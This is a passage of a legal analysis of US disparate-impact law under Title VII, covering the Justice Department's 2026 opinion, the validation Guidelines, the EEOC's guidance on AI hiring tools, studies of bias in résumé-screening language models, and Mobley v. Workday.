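A related problem would arise if only minorities could bring disparate-impact claims. OLC notes that the constitutional scholar Richard Primus read Title VII that way in *Equal Protection and Disparate Impact: Round Three* (2003). Such a statute would draw a racial line, and OLC is confident that courts would strike it down. OLC avoids the problem by relying on *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025), a suit by a heterosexual woman who said she had lost jobs to gay colleagues. The Supreme Court held that Title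 VII gives majority-group plaintiffs the same protection as anyone else. *Ames* was a disparate treatment case, but OLC thinks its logic covers disparate impact. If so, more requirements would be open to challenge. White applicants could sue over a conscientiousness test on which Black applicants score slightly higher, which makes Heriot's complaint more plausible.

Primus also distinguished two purposes that disparate-impact law might serve: catching hidden intentional discrimination, and breaking down inherited racial hierarchies whether or not anyone now intends them. The second purpose is harder to reconcile with the Constitution, under which racial aims are suspect. OLC borrows Primus's phrase "evidentiary device" and treats the first purpose as the only legitimate one.

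*The Future of Disparate Impact* (Primus, 2010) offers three readings of *Ricci*. Under the broadest, any attempt to correct a racial disparity is disparate treatment, and the whole doctrine is probably unconstitutional. Under the second, the problem was that a city, rather than a court, imposed the remedy. Under the third, the problem was that the city disappointed identifiable people who had already studied for the exam and passed it. Disparate-impact law could survive either narrower reading. OLC's argument is closest to the broadest one, which the *Ricci* majority did not adopt.

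### From voting districts to hiring

In *Louisiana v. Callais* (April 2026), the Supreme Court struck down a Louisiana congressional map with a second majority-Black district. The state had added the district to try to comply with section 2 of the Voting Rights Act, which Congress amended in 1982 to cover discriminatory results. The Court held, six to three, that section 2 imposes liability only when circumstances support "a strong inference that intentional discrimination occurred." According to the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Redistricting*, section 2 therefore did not require the new district, and the state had no compelling reason to use race in drawing it.

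The justices said they needed only to "update the framework" of *Thornburg v. Gingles* (1986), which had governed such claims for 40 years, and did not overrule it. OLC quotes that language and proposes to update *Griggs* in the same way. The legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2026) welcomed the opinion and called Scalia's question "now primed for resolution" by a very different Court. Just Security's *Callais Kills Voting Rights Act* objects that the justices turned a statute about results back into a ban on purposeful discrimination, which the Constitution already prohibited.

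Part of the reasoning in *Callais* does not apply to private employers. Congress passed section 2 under its power to enforce the Fifteenth Amendment, which forbids only intentional discrimination in voting, and the Court read the statute to stay within that power. Kim and Johnson point out that for Title VII, Congress can also rely on its Commerce Clause power, which does not depend on anyone's intent. This doesn't refute OLC's argument, because Congress may not use any of its powers to make employers discriminate by race. The remaining question is whether Title VII does that.

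The facts also differ, because Louisiana sorted voters by race to create a district, and an employer doesn't sort anyone by race when it drops a diploma rule. The EEO Leaders give reasons of this kind for calling *Callais* a poor basis for narrowing employment law. OLC's argument is stronger as a prediction about the current justices, since six of them have just read something close to an intent requirement into a statute that Congress had amended to remove one.

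### Reading intent into Griggs and the 1991 Act

OLC relies on the rule of constitutional avoidance. When one reading of a statute would raise serious constitutional doubts, a court should choose another, but only if the alternative is "fairly possible." The first obstacle to OLC's reading is *Griggs*, where the Supreme Court imposed liability even though it left in place a finding that Duke Power had no discriminatory purpose.

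OLC answers that the finding was controversial and that the risk of intentional discrimination was serious, pointing to the company's segregated jobs and the timing of its tests. It also invokes Chief Justice Burger's allusion to the fable of the stork and the fox, in which one animal offers milk in a vessel the other can't use because it wants the other to go without. But Burger used the fable to make a different point. He wrote that Congress now required employers to take account of "the posture and condition of the job-seeker," which concerns the applicant's circumstances rather than the employer's motives.

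Other decisions support OLC's position better. In *Albemarle*, the Court described an employer's failure to use a less discriminatory alternative as evidence of "pretext," as if the test were meant to expose a hidden motive. In *Watson*, Justice O'Connor wrote that some neutral practices work in much the same way as intentional discrimination, but she was referring to practices adopted "without a deliberately discriminatory motive."

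The 1991 Act is a harder obstacle. OLC describes Congress as having "acquiesced" in *Griggs*, but Congress wrote disparate impact into the statute, with a defence and a burden of proof, without mentioning intent. It also denied compensatory and punitive damages to workers who prove only disparate impact, which suggests it saw disparate impact and intentional discrimination as different wrongs. OLC could reply that a plaintiff who shows only a strong likelihood of intent has proved less than one who proves intent, and so deserves a smaller remedy.

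The wording of the 1964 Act supports both sides. OLC relies on the words "because of" race. According to the Husch Blackwell summary, the EEO Leaders stress that the Act has always covered practices that "deprive or tend to deprive" people of opportunities.

OLC quotes Scalia's suggestion that disparate impact might survive as an evidentiary tool to "smoke out" intentional discrimination, but Scalia himself doubted that this would work. He said the provisions arguably "sweep too broadly" for that purpose, because they give no defence to an employer who acted in good faith. If he was right, OLC has not found a fairly possible reading of Title VII. That would not help the doctrine's supporters, since Scalia thought the provisions might then be invalid. No other justice joined his concurrence, as the EEO Leaders emphasise.

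### The three corrections

| Issue | Title VII as courts have applied it | OLC's correction |
|---|---|---|
| Justification | The employer must persuade the court that the practice is job related and consistent with business necessity | The practice need only be a rational, convenient or helpful way to serve a valid purpose, and courts should presume that common requirements are job related |
| Cause | Workers must prove that a particular practice causes the disparity | Workers must also allege facts showing this at the start of the case, and rule out external causes |
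| Alternative | Workers must identify an available practice that serves the employer's needs with a smaller disparity | The alternative must be equally effective, with cost taken into account |

OLC's largest change is to the employer's justification, since it would excuse any practice with a plausible connection to the job. In support, it cites *M'Culloch v. Maryland* (1819), in which Chief Justice John Marshall observed that "necessary" often means no more than convenient or useful. Marshall was interpreting the Constitution's grant of powers to Congress, whereas the 1991 Act tells courts to take the meaning of "business necessity" from the Supreme Court's decisions before *Wards Cove*. Those decisions are inconsistent, but even *Wards Cove*, which Congress set out to reverse, applied a stricter standard than OLC's by requiring a practice to serve the employer's goals "in a significant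 way."

OLC acknowledges that Congress put the burden of proof on employers in 1991, but its presumption that common requirements are job related would in effect make workers prove that a requirement is irrational. The EEO Leaders argue that this contradicts the statute and would encourage employers to use criteria they have never tested.

The causation requirement is closest to existing law, since Congress kept the rule that workers must identify a particular practice. It could still end many cases early, because a rejected applicant would have to allege facts about what caused the disparity before getting the employer's records, and rarely knows how many people of each race passed each step.

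When OLC quotes the statute on alternative practices, it inserts the words "[an equally effective]," which come from the *Watson* plurality and *Wards Cove*, not from Congress. *Wards Cove* was decided just after the statute's cutoff date. OLC adds that an employer should win if the cost or effectiveness of an alternative is "reasonably debatable." In *Jones v. City of Boston*, the officers got a trial because a jury could have found that hair tests followed by urine tests would serve the police department just as well. Under OLC's standard, the city could have argued that it should win because the question needed a jury.

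OLC leaves age discrimination law alone because the Constitution treats age classifications much more leniently than racial ones. Yet it applies its corrections to sex as well as race, even though almost all of its constitutional argument is about race and Title VII expressly lets employers hire by sex in narrow circumstances.

### The attack on validation

The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (OLC) considers the Uniform Guidelines' validation requirement both unlawful and unconstitutional. OLC counts the items that the Guidelines label "essential" in a validation study report.

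| Kind of validation | "Essential" items, by OLC's count |
|---|---|
| Criterion-related | 34 |
| Content | 19 |
| Construct | 25 |

The items include a full description of every measure of job performance, the averages and standard deviations of the scores, and any statistical adjustments. A report that leaves one out is incomplete unless the employer can justify the omission. OLC quotes Heriot, who calls the requirements "incomprehensible" to the typical employer and mentions a popular 192-page guide to them. OLC also objects that the Guidelines make employers find out which step of a selection process caused a disparity, although under Title VII that task falls to workers.

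The usual burden is smaller than these counts suggest. An employer normally relies on one kind of validation, so only one of the three lists applies. A psychologist would report many of the items anyway. The Guidelines also exempt procedures without an adverse impact, though OLC responds that an employer has to examine its results by race to know whether the exemption applies. For a small employer, the validation study itself is a bigger obstacle than the paperwork.

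OLC cites *Lopez v. City of Lawrence* as an example of the expensive litigation that validation leads to. But Boston won that case even though its own expert thought its selection process was barely valid, so courts do not always hold employers to an exacting standard. The demand for validation also predates the 1978 Guidelines, since *Albemarle* required it in 1975. Shorter and clearer Guidelines would meet much of Heriot's complaint, whereas OLC's presumption of job-relatedness would let many employers win without a validation study. The EEO Leaders fear that these would include employers using untested AI tools.

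### The Griggs diploma rule under OLC's reading

OLC lists high school graduation requirements among the criteria it presumes to be job-related, alongside background checks, aptitude tests and SAT scores. Duke Power had such a requirement, and the justices who heard *Griggs* unanimously held it unlawful.

Duke Power could argue that the state's segregated schools caused the gap in diplomas. The workers would give the usual answer, that the company's diploma requirement turned that gap into a disparity in hiring. OLC requires the practice "itself (not external factors or other employer practices)" to cause the disparity, and either side could argue that this standard favors it.

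The company would have an easier time justifying the diploma rule. If a diploma only has to be helpful, and the court presumes that it is, the company may not even need the vice president's testimony, which failed to save it in 1971. The workers could again point to white employees who had done well without diplomas, but that would show only that the plant could manage without the rule, not that the rule had no plausible connection to the work. The workers would also struggle to prove that an alternative was equally effective, since nobody had measured how effective the diploma rule was.

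When Duke Power introduced the diploma rule in 1955, it did not need the rule to keep Black workers out of the better departments, because it openly barred them. But it extended the rule in 1965 as it dropped the race bar, and a court might see that timing as a sign of intentional discrimination. OLC, however, treats each of its corrections as a prerequisite for liability, so the disparate impact claim would still fail if the diploma requirement counts as job related. The workers would then have to prove disparate treatment, and the lower courts had already rejected that claim, so Duke Power would probably win.

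| Requirement | Under *Griggs* and later decisions | Under OLC's corrections |
|---|---|---|
| Duke Power's diploma rule | Unlawful | Probably lawful, because a diploma could plausibly help |
| Alabama's height and weight limits for prison guards | Unlawful | Probably lawful, because size is plausibly related to strength |
| The delivery company's ten-mile limit, with no evidence about lateness | Unlawful | Probably lawful, because a short commute could help punctuality |
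| The driving certificate, which predicts success equally well in both groups | Probably lawful, unless a suitable alternative exists | Lawful, unless an equally effective alternative exists |

The corrections matter more to employers who never checked whether their hiring criteria work than to employers whose criteria do work. OLC would defend that result, because an employer who sensibly believes that diplomas matter, but hasn't tested the belief, probably does not mean to exclude anyone. On Burger's reading of Title VII, however, the doctrine exists to reach that employer.

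### Whom the opinion binds

The opinion binds at least the EEOC, which asked for it. Lawyers differ on whether it binds other agencies. Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact* says it binds only the EEOC, while CWC's *DOJ Opinion Letter Questions EEOC Disparate Impact Framework and Uniform Guidelines* says that OLC opinions bind the executive branch. The second view fits OLC's usual role. The difference matters because the Justice Department also sues state and local employers under Title VII. Neither the firms nor the agency thinks the opinion amends the statute or binds judges, and Sullivan & Cromwell's *DOJ Issues Opinion on Disparate-Impact Liability* (2026) advises employers to weigh any changes against existing law.

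The good-faith defence in section 713(b) covers reliance on written interpretations and opinions of the EEOC, but this opinion comes from the Justice Department. An employer that relies on it to stop validating its tests apparently cannot invoke the defence unless the EEOC adopts the reasoning in a document of its own. Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* reports that the opinion also cannot protect employers from private lawsuits or state enforcement.

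As of early December 2026, no court appears to have ruled on OLC's reasoning about Title VII. Employers will probably cite the opinion in disparate-impact cases, but judges do not have to defer to it. In March 2026, before OLC issued the opinion, a federal court in California rejected OLC's reading of a statute on funding for the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, in a case the National Women's Law Center cites.

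The Supreme Court may address part of the argument sooner. On October 19, 2026, it agreed to hear *Association for Education Fairness v. Montgomery County Board of Education*, according to the civil rights research group PRRAC (2026). Parents in Maryland say the county designed its neutral admissions policy for four selective middle schools to admit more Black and Latino pupils at the expense of Asian Americans. Pupils enter a lottery if they score well enough on a standardised test, and those from more affluent schools need higher scores. The lower courts dismissed the suit because Asian American pupils still won places at a higher rate than their share of applicants (Balingit, 2026, *Supreme Court to hear case on race in middle school admissions*). The justices will decide whether a group challenging a neutral policy must show disproportionate harm to prove intentional discrimination.

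According to Law360's *Justices Poised To Scrutinize Bias Test Disfavored By Trump*, if the parents win, white applicants may find it easier to sue an employer that dropped a test because of its racial results, even if the employer still hires white applicants at a higher rate than others. Such a ruling would support OLC's view that a neutral change can be racial discrimination, but it would not decide whether Title VII pushes employers to make such changes.

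## Automated hiring tools as selection procedures

The EEOC explained how its approach to disparate impact applies to hiring software three years before the Justice Department called that approach unconstitutional. Employers were already using résumé scanners that look for keywords, chatbots that turn away people who lack a stated requirement, video software that rates facial expressions and speech, and games that produce a "job fit" score. Title VII covers all these tools because it applies to employment practices of every kind. Deciding what counts as a selection rate, a practice or a justification is harder when employers use a model to select candidates.

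### The EEOC's seven answers

The EEOC's *Assessing Adverse Impact in Software, Algorithms, and Artificial Intelligence*, issued on May 18, 2023, consists of seven questions and answers about the first step of a disparate impact case. It does not cover job-relatedness or intentional discrimination. The agency called it technical assistance without the force of law, and the law firm Littler noted that the full Commission does not vote on such documents. An employer that followed it therefore probably could not have claimed the good-faith defence in section 713(b), which protects reliance on an opinion of the Commission.

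The first answer was that a tool is a selection procedure whenever an employer uses it to make or inform a decision about hiring, promotion or dismissal, even if a recruiter only takes its score into account. The second was that employers can check a tool like any other procedure, by comparing selection rates between groups, including groups defined by more than one trait, such as Asian women.

The third question was whether an employer is responsible for a tool that a vendor designed or runs. The EEOC answered "in many cases, yes," even if the vendor had wrongly assured the employer that the tool had no adverse impact. It suggested that employers ask vendors what they had done to measure the tool's effect on each group. *Mobley v. Workday* concerns whether the vendor is also liable.

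The fourth and fifth answers explained selection rates and the four-fifths rule with an example. Eighty white and 40 Black applicants take a personality test scored by an algorithm, and 48 white and 12 Black applicants advance. The selection rates are 60% and 30%, so the impact ratio is 0.50, below the rule's threshold of 0.80. The gap is also about 3.1 standard deviations, so a court that preferred a significance test would reach the same result.

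In its sixth answer, the EEOC warned employers not to rely on the four-fifths rule alone. It called the rule "merely a rule of thumb" and said it might not accept compliance with it as proof that a tool is lawful. It advised employers to ask vendors whether they had used that rule or a test of statistical significance. The two can give different results when a tool screens many people, as hiring software often does.

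The seventh answer went furthest. An employer that finds an adverse impact while developing a tool can change the tool or choose another, and the EEOC observed that development may produce several algorithms that work about equally well. An employer that considered a less discriminatory algorithm and did not adopt it could therefore be liable, and the developer's discarded models would become evidence. But an employer that buys a finished product may never hear of the vendor's discarded models, and it is unclear how it could have "refused" them, as Title VII requires for this kind of liability.

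The EEOC removed the document from its website in January 2025, after the change of administration. Employers' obligations stayed the same, because it only applied the statute, the Uniform Guidelines and earlier decisions to a new kind of test.

### Why iTutorGroup was not a disparate impact case

*EEOC Settles First-of-Its-Kind AI Bias in Hiring Lawsuit* (Bloomberg Government, August 2023) described a settlement with iTutorGroup as the agency's first over AI discrimination in hiring. The company hired people in the United States to teach English online to students in China. According to the EEOC (2023), the company programmed its application software to reject women aged 55 or older and men aged 60 or older, and turned away more than 200 qualified applicants. HR Dive reported that one woman was rejected immediately, then was offered an interview after she reapplied about a day later with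 a more recent birth date and otherwise identical information.

The law firm Seyfarth noted that the complaint alleged only a request for birth dates and automatic cut-offs. On that account, the software applied a fixed rule rather than one learned from data. The EEOC sued for intentional discrimination under the Age Discrimination in Employment Act, and it did not need selection rates to make its case because the criterion was age itself rather than a neutral stand-in for age. The lower limit for women also looks like open sex discrimination, since the software would have rejected a woman of 57 and considered a man of the same age.

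iTutorGroup denied the allegations and agreed to pay $365,000. The case confirms that an employer cannot avoid liability by having software carry out a discriminatory instruction. It offers no help with a model that nobody instructed to discriminate.

### The selection rate of a tool that rejects nobody

Suppose an employer receives 1,000 applications for an office job, 500 from each of two groups. Its résumé ranker scores everyone and lists them from highest to lowest. Recruiters start at the top and stop when they have enough people to interview. The point where they stop works as a pass mark, even though the vendor can truthfully say that the tool rejects nobody.

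The table assumes that both groups' scores follow bell curves of the same width and that group A's average is 0.3 standard deviations higher.

| Recruiters read | From group A | From group B | Impact ratio | Gap in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The top 900 | 463 | 437 | 0.94 | 2.7 |
| The top 500 | 280 | 220 | 0.79 | 3.8 |
| The top 200 | 121 | 79 | 0.65 | 3.3 |
| The top 50 | 33 | 17 | 0.52 | 2.3 |

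The scores are the same in every row, so the impact ratio depends on how far down the ranking the employer reads. A vendor that quotes one ratio for its product has assumed a stopping point, and an employer that reads only the top 50 applications could have a far worse ratio than the vendor's figure. To find its own ratio, the employer needs a record of which applications its recruiters opened.

If recruiters read every application and see the rank beside it, the ranker may still be a selection procedure, because it informs their decisions. But workers would then have to show that the ranking, rather than the recruiters' own reading, caused the gap in interviews. Under section 5G of the Uniform Guidelines, an employer may also need stronger evidence to justify ranking applicants than to justify passing or failing them, because in a ranking every extra point counts as a sign of a better worker.

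### A feature, the model or the cut-off

Workers have to identify the particular practice that causes a disparity. With a résumé ranker, they could point to at least three practices, and their choice affects what the employer has to defend.

| Practice | What workers must show | What the employer must justify |
|---|---|---|
| A feature, such as a deduction for gaps in employment | The deduction lowers women's selection rate | People with gaps do the job worse |
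| The model's overall score | Women rank lower | The score predicts performance in this job |
| The cut-off | Fewer women clear it | The mark is no higher than the job warrants |

A simple ranking tool might add or subtract a fixed number of points for each item in a résumé. An expert with access to the tool could remove the deduction for employment gaps, run the applications again and count how many more women would reach the interview. The deduction can then be analyzed like any other employment practice. A large language model has no such list of points. The effect of a gap may depend on everything else in the résumé, and if the employer hides the gap, the model may infer it from graduation or promotion dates.

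Workers would probably challenge the overall score of a model like that, invoking the exception for processes whose elements cannot be separated for analysis. The Guidelines support this approach because they define a selection procedure to include a "combination of measures." An employer could object that software is easier to separate into elements than a manager's judgment, because anyone who has the model can change one line of a résumé and run it again to see how the score changes. That argument is stronger if the employer gives the workers' expert access to the model than if it calls the model a trade secret.

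The employer usually sets the cut-off score, even when a vendor built the rest of the tool. The cut-off raises the same problem as the running test for transit police in *Lanning*, where evidence that faster runners did better on the job could not establish how fast an officer had to be. Even if a tool's scores predict performance well overall, they may be of little use in predicting whether the 200th applicant would do better than the 201st.

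### Whether predicting past decisions is enough

Many hiring models are trained on an employer's past decisions. A résumé ranker trained on five years of recruiters' decisions about whom to interview might match those decisions 90% of the time. This would show that the ranker can reproduce the recruiters' choices, but not that they chose well. To validate the ranker under the Guidelines, the employer would normally have to compare its scores with how people later performed on the job. *Albemarle* suggests that a supervisor's vague ratings would not be enough if they were the only measure of performance.

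Barocas and Selbst (2016) feared, in *Big Data's Disparate Impact*, that data mining would make disparate impact claims easier for employers to defend against. They read the case law and the Guidelines as allowing an employer to justify a practice that predicts future outcomes on the job. Data mining searches large datasets for such predictive patterns, so an employer could defend a model that worked as intended, whatever disparity it caused. The disparity might come from choices that nobody made with race or sex in mind, such as whose records the model learned from or whether the developers defined a good employee by sales, speed or length of service. Barocas and Selbst describe the harm as "almost always" unintentional, so a disparate treatment claim would not help either.

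Kim (2017), in *Data-Driven Discrimination at Work*, replied that courts should not apply the doctrine so mechanically. If "job related" means only that a model's score correlates with something about the job, every competently built model passes. The correlation might reflect a cause of good work, or it might come from miscoded records, an unrepresentative sample or an omitted variable, as with the high school wrestlers. Kim would require the employer to show that its model is "statistically valid and substantively meaningful," because the employer is in a better position than a rejected applicant to know how the model was built.

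Kim finds support in section 703(a)(2), which forbids employers to "classify" applicants in any way that tends to deprive them of opportunities because of race or sex. The terms disparate impact and business necessity appear in section 703(k) but not in that clause, so Kim reads the clause as a separate prohibition on what Kim calls classification bias. This reading would partly favour employers, who could defend a model by showing that the whole hiring process had balanced results. The Supreme Court did not allow that defence in *Connecticut v. Teal*. Under Kim's reading, employers should also keep data on race and sex, which they need to find the bias.

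A court would have to depart from precedent to adopt this reading, because the Supreme Court has long treated section 703(a)(2) as the source of disparate impact. But it could reach much of the same result through *Albemarle*, where statistically significant correlations were not enough to justify tests that lacked a job analysis. *Applying Old Rules to New Tools* proposes a similar standard for algorithms, under which a model's validity depends on whether it reflects the important job functions identified by a proper job analysis. It also proposes replacing significance tests with a more flexible test of reasonableness, since almost any correlation is statistically significant in a large enough dataset. *Incomprehensible Discrimination*, a fictional judgment set in *Zootopia*, is also slightly more optimistic than Barocas and Selbst about what existing law can do.

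Requiring a meaningful correlation removes criteria like wrestling, but it may not remove a criterion that makes sense and still burdens one group. Kim gives the example of Evolv, an analytics company that found that the distance between home and work strongly predicted how long employees stayed. Evolv left distance out of its hiring model because housing patterns track race. Had it kept distance in, an employer could have justified the model under Barocas and Selbst's reading, and perhaps under Kim's test too, since a long commute is an understandable reason to quit. Workers would then have to challenge the criterion at the third step by proposing a better alternative. Kim suggests that an employer in Evolv's position might offer flexible hours or transit passes.

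Kim also worries that if liability is too strict, employers might stop checking their models for disparities or go back to managers who are more biased than the software. How serious that risk is depends on how today's tools treat applicants.

### Amazon and the first name-swapping studies

Reuters reported in October 2018 that Amazon had abandoned a recruiting model it began building in 2014. The model learned from ten years of résumés, most of them from men, and rated applicants from one to five stars. It gave lower ratings to résumés that contained the word "women's," as in captain of a women's chess club, and to graduates of two women's colleges. Engineers corrected for those terms but could not rule out that the model would use other proxies for sex. Amazon said its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates. The episode illustrates how a model can learn a proxy, but the size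 of the effect is unknown because no selection rates became public.

In a 2024 study, Kyra Wilson and Aylin Caliskan measured the effect of names on résumé screening with embedding models. These models turn text into lists of numbers so that software can rank résumés by their similarity to a job description. Wilson and Caliskan put names typical of Black and white men and women on more than 500 real résumés and compared the résumés with more than 500 job descriptions. Three models significantly favoured white-associated names in 85.1% of cases and female-associated names in 11.1%.

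Those percentages measure how often a preference appeared, not how large it was. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026) used the same data to calculate selection rates when an employer takes the top-ranked candidates. For one of the models, GritLM, the lowest group's rate averaged 0.763 times the highest group's, just below four fifths. Part of that shortfall could be chance when an employer takes only a few candidates, because one of several groups will usually have the lowest rate even if the model treats them all alike.

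### Newer language models point in different directions

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, repeated the experiment with 14 general-purpose language models released between May 2023 and April 2026. They built pairs of fictitious candidates for about 6,000 real entry-level job postings. In the race pairs, both candidates had the same education, work history, age and sex, but one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively white one. Each model acted as a hiring manager and decided whether to offer a phone interview. Each judged 24,024 race pairs, and 13 of the models also judged 48,048 pairs that differed by sex.

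| Model | White rate minus Black rate, in percentage points | Male rate minus female rate, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | +2.12 | +1.92 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | No significant gap | −5.80 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | −1.04 | −2.12 |
| Gemma-4-31B | −0.67 | −0.18 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | No significant gap | No significant gap |

GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, was the only model that favoured white or male names. Its racial gap was somewhat larger than the 1.6 points an earlier experiment found among human recruiters and other screeners at large US companies. Every later model either showed no significant gap or favoured Black and female names, with racial gaps of up to 3.01 points.

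McNemar's test for significance uses only the pairs in which a model gave the two candidates different answers. GPT-3.5-turbo did so in 1,396 pairs, choosing the white name in 953 and the Black name in 443. If names made no difference, the two counts should be about equal. The test statistic is (|953 − 443| − 1)² ÷ 1,396, or about 186, and anything above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level.

Gao and colleagues suggest that developers' later training first reversed the old bias and then reduced it. That is plausible, but their panel includes only one model from 2023, and they did not test what caused the change. Most of these gaps also would not violate the four-fifths rule. A gap of 3.01 points brings the impact ratio below 0.80 only if the favoured group's interview rate is under about 15%.

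Other experiments find larger gaps in the same direction. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks in which adding realistic details about the employer produced differences of up to 12 points in interview rates, in favour of Black and female candidates. Simple instructions to avoid bias did not prevent this. The paper also cites a study of about 361,000 résumés in which a GPT model gave higher scores to women but lower scores to Black men. Averages for each sex or race alone could hide this pattern. A tilt towards women or Black applicants can also create legal risk for an employer, because Title VII protects men and white applicants on the same terms.

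In their own experiment, Keita and colleagues found that men had an advantage in estimated pay. They made 12 versions of each of 2,484 anonymised résumés, one for each combination of two sexes and six racial or ethnic groups. They then had five language models estimate a salary for each version in two roles, a regular recruiter and a senior expert. The average estimate was 0.98% to 2.82% higher for the male versions in all ten combinations of model and role. Differences by race were less consistent.

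The two versions differed in wording as well as in name, title and pronouns. The men's résumés used words such as "decisive" and the women's used words such as "empathetic," because people often describe men and women that way. When Keita and colleagues separated the effect of wording from that of name, title and pronouns in four of the models, masculine wording raised the estimate every time. A male name, title and pronouns raised it in three models playing the regular recruiter and in one playing the senior expert. Where that effect was clear, it explained roughly a third to three fifths of the gap.

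This does not necessarily contradict Gao and colleagues, because a model could be slightly more likely to recommend a woman for an interview and still suggest paying her less. An employer that audits only its interview decisions would miss the pay disparity.

The wording of a job advertisement can also matter. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) tested six models whose weights anyone can download. Advertisements that stressed traits such as assertiveness lowered the models' recommendation scores for female candidates, and language that hinted at excluding outsiders lowered the scores of non-white candidates by much more. Models playing non-white job seekers also expressed less interest in applying, which recalls the women in *Dothard* who might never have applied to be prison guards. But the differences came mainly from explicit labels giving the candidate's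 race or sex, which ordinary résumés do not have.

### Real applicants at 156 employers

All of these experiments used invented candidates or altered résumés. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses records of about 4.2 million real applications from pymetrics, a vendor whose software scored applicants on how they played online games. The games measured traits such as willingness to take risks and processing speed, and the models did not use names or résumés. For each position, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish at least 50 of the employer's current staff from random people in its database. Pymetrics recommended applicants who scored above 0.5, and employers typically rejected the rest.

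Across all positions, pymetrics recommended 58.3% of white applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants, an impact ratio of 0.90. An earlier analysis by the vendor's researchers had also found no problem in the combined figures. Bommasani and colleagues looked at each position separately and counted an adverse impact only if the ratio was below 0.80 and the gap was statistically significant. Of the 772 positions with enough data on Black applicants, 10.6% met both conditions after a correction for the false alarms that hundreds of tests would produce. Those positions received about a quarter of all applications from Black applicants. If pymetrics had recommended Black applicants for them at the same rate as the most successful group, 11,513 more of their applications would have gone forward.

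The company with two depots had a disparity only when the depots' figures were combined, whereas here combining the figures hid disparities at particular employers. Bommasani and colleagues give the example of a tool that recommends only men as doctors and only women as nurses, which could still recommend men and women at equal rates overall. The sample audit accompanying New York City's law on hiring tools appears to combine data in this way.

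The vendor had tried to remove adverse impact from each model before use, so the results also suggest that a model can pass its tests in development and produce different results with real applicants. But only about 40% of applicants gave their race, and many were outside the United States, where Title VII would not normally apply. Bommasani and colleagues also had no data on job performance, so they could not judge whether the models were job related or whether a less discriminatory one existed. The training method does not establish that the models were job related, because pymetrics trained them to distinguish current staff from other people, and a model that can do this may not be able to identify which staff are good at their jobs.

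The study also found that 4% of people who applied to ten positions were recommended for none of them. If the decisions for ten average positions had been independent, only about one person in 6,000 would have been rejected for all ten. Part of the difference could be that weaker candidates apply more often or aim for more selective jobs. But applicants could also repeat the assessment games only once every 330 days, so one poor performance could affect their applications to several employers. Someone whom similar models reject everywhere for reasons unrelated to race or sex has no obvious disparate impact claim under Title VII for this harm.

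### What swapping a name can prove

An experiment that changes only the applicant's name shows whether the name affects the result. If workers proved that names affected the results of the tool their employer actually used, the employer would have great difficulty showing business necessity, because a name has nothing to do with how well someone does a job. Such a finding is closer to evidence of disparate treatment than of disparate impact, although a court would still have to decide whose motive it shows when no person meant to favour anyone.

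A result of zero proves much less. If the delivery company's software rejects every driver without a diploma and ignores everything else, changing the name on an application never changes the outcome, but the software still accepts 90% of white applicants and 60% of Black applicants. Disparate impact concerns the people who actually apply, whose schooling, addresses and work histories differ, and the experiment holds those constant. The experiment is even less informative when software removes personal information from a résumé before scoring it, as in a system described in *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (2025), because the model would never receive the name that an auditor had changed.

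Audits of general-purpose models are also limited because an employer's product may use different instructions, a different version of the model and a different cut-off. Results vary between models even in the same experiment, so an average across 14 models is poor evidence about any one employer.

Yu, Park and Moon (2026), in *PopResume*, tried to keep the differences between applicants in the experiment. They generated 60,884 résumés for five occupations, using government surveys and other population data so that education, experience, names and home states varied with race and sex roughly as they do among American workers. They then divided the difference in a model's average scores into three parts:

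total gap = direct effect + effect through qualifications + effect through proxies

Qualifications are education and years of experience, and the proxies are a person's name and home state. The direct effect is the rest of the total effect. In 6 of 120 combinations of model, occupation, résumé format and trait, the direct effect and the effects of qualifications and proxies cancelled out, so an auditor who looked only at the total would have found nothing wrong. In 53 combinations, qualifications and proxies both had a significant effect. Of the 80 combinations in which the résumé included no photograph, 49 had a significant direct effect, even though the text didn't state the person's race or sex. Without a photograph, the models could infer race or sex only from details such as the name, so the boundary between a direct effect and a proxy is less clear than the formula suggests.

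Yu and colleagues treat the effect through qualifications as potentially defensible and the effect through proxies as impermissible, though they acknowledge that the classification depends on context. The distinction is less clear under Title VII. Their model counts education as a qualification, but Duke Power could not justify requiring a diploma.

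## Who answers for a vendor's tool: Mobley v. Workday

An employer that buys hiring software usually remains responsible under Title VII for how it selects people. The law is less clear on whether a rejected applicant can also sue the software's vendor. Title VII covers employers, employment agencies and unions, and a software vendor is not obviously any of these. But section 701(b) defines "employer" to include "any agent" of an employer, and it does not define "agent". In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal judge in San Francisco has let applicants sue Workday on the theory that it acted as its customers' agent.

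### The allegations

Workday sells personnel software to more than 11,500 organisations. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued it in February 2023 without naming any employer. He alleges that he has applied since 2017 for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's screening tools, and that all of them rejected him. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* describes rejection emails that arrived outside business hours and within an hour of an application.

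Mobley's résumé lists Morehouse, a historically Black college, which the plaintiffs say could have revealed his race. They also allege that Workday trains its AI on employers' existing workforces, so that it learns to prefer similar people. Workday disputes this, as Columbus' BIN 1230 (2026) reported in *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action*. The complaint links Workday's tools to pymetrics, a vendor whose games scored applicants by comparing them with current employees. Workday told the judge that its Assessment Connector only lets employers use features made by other companies.

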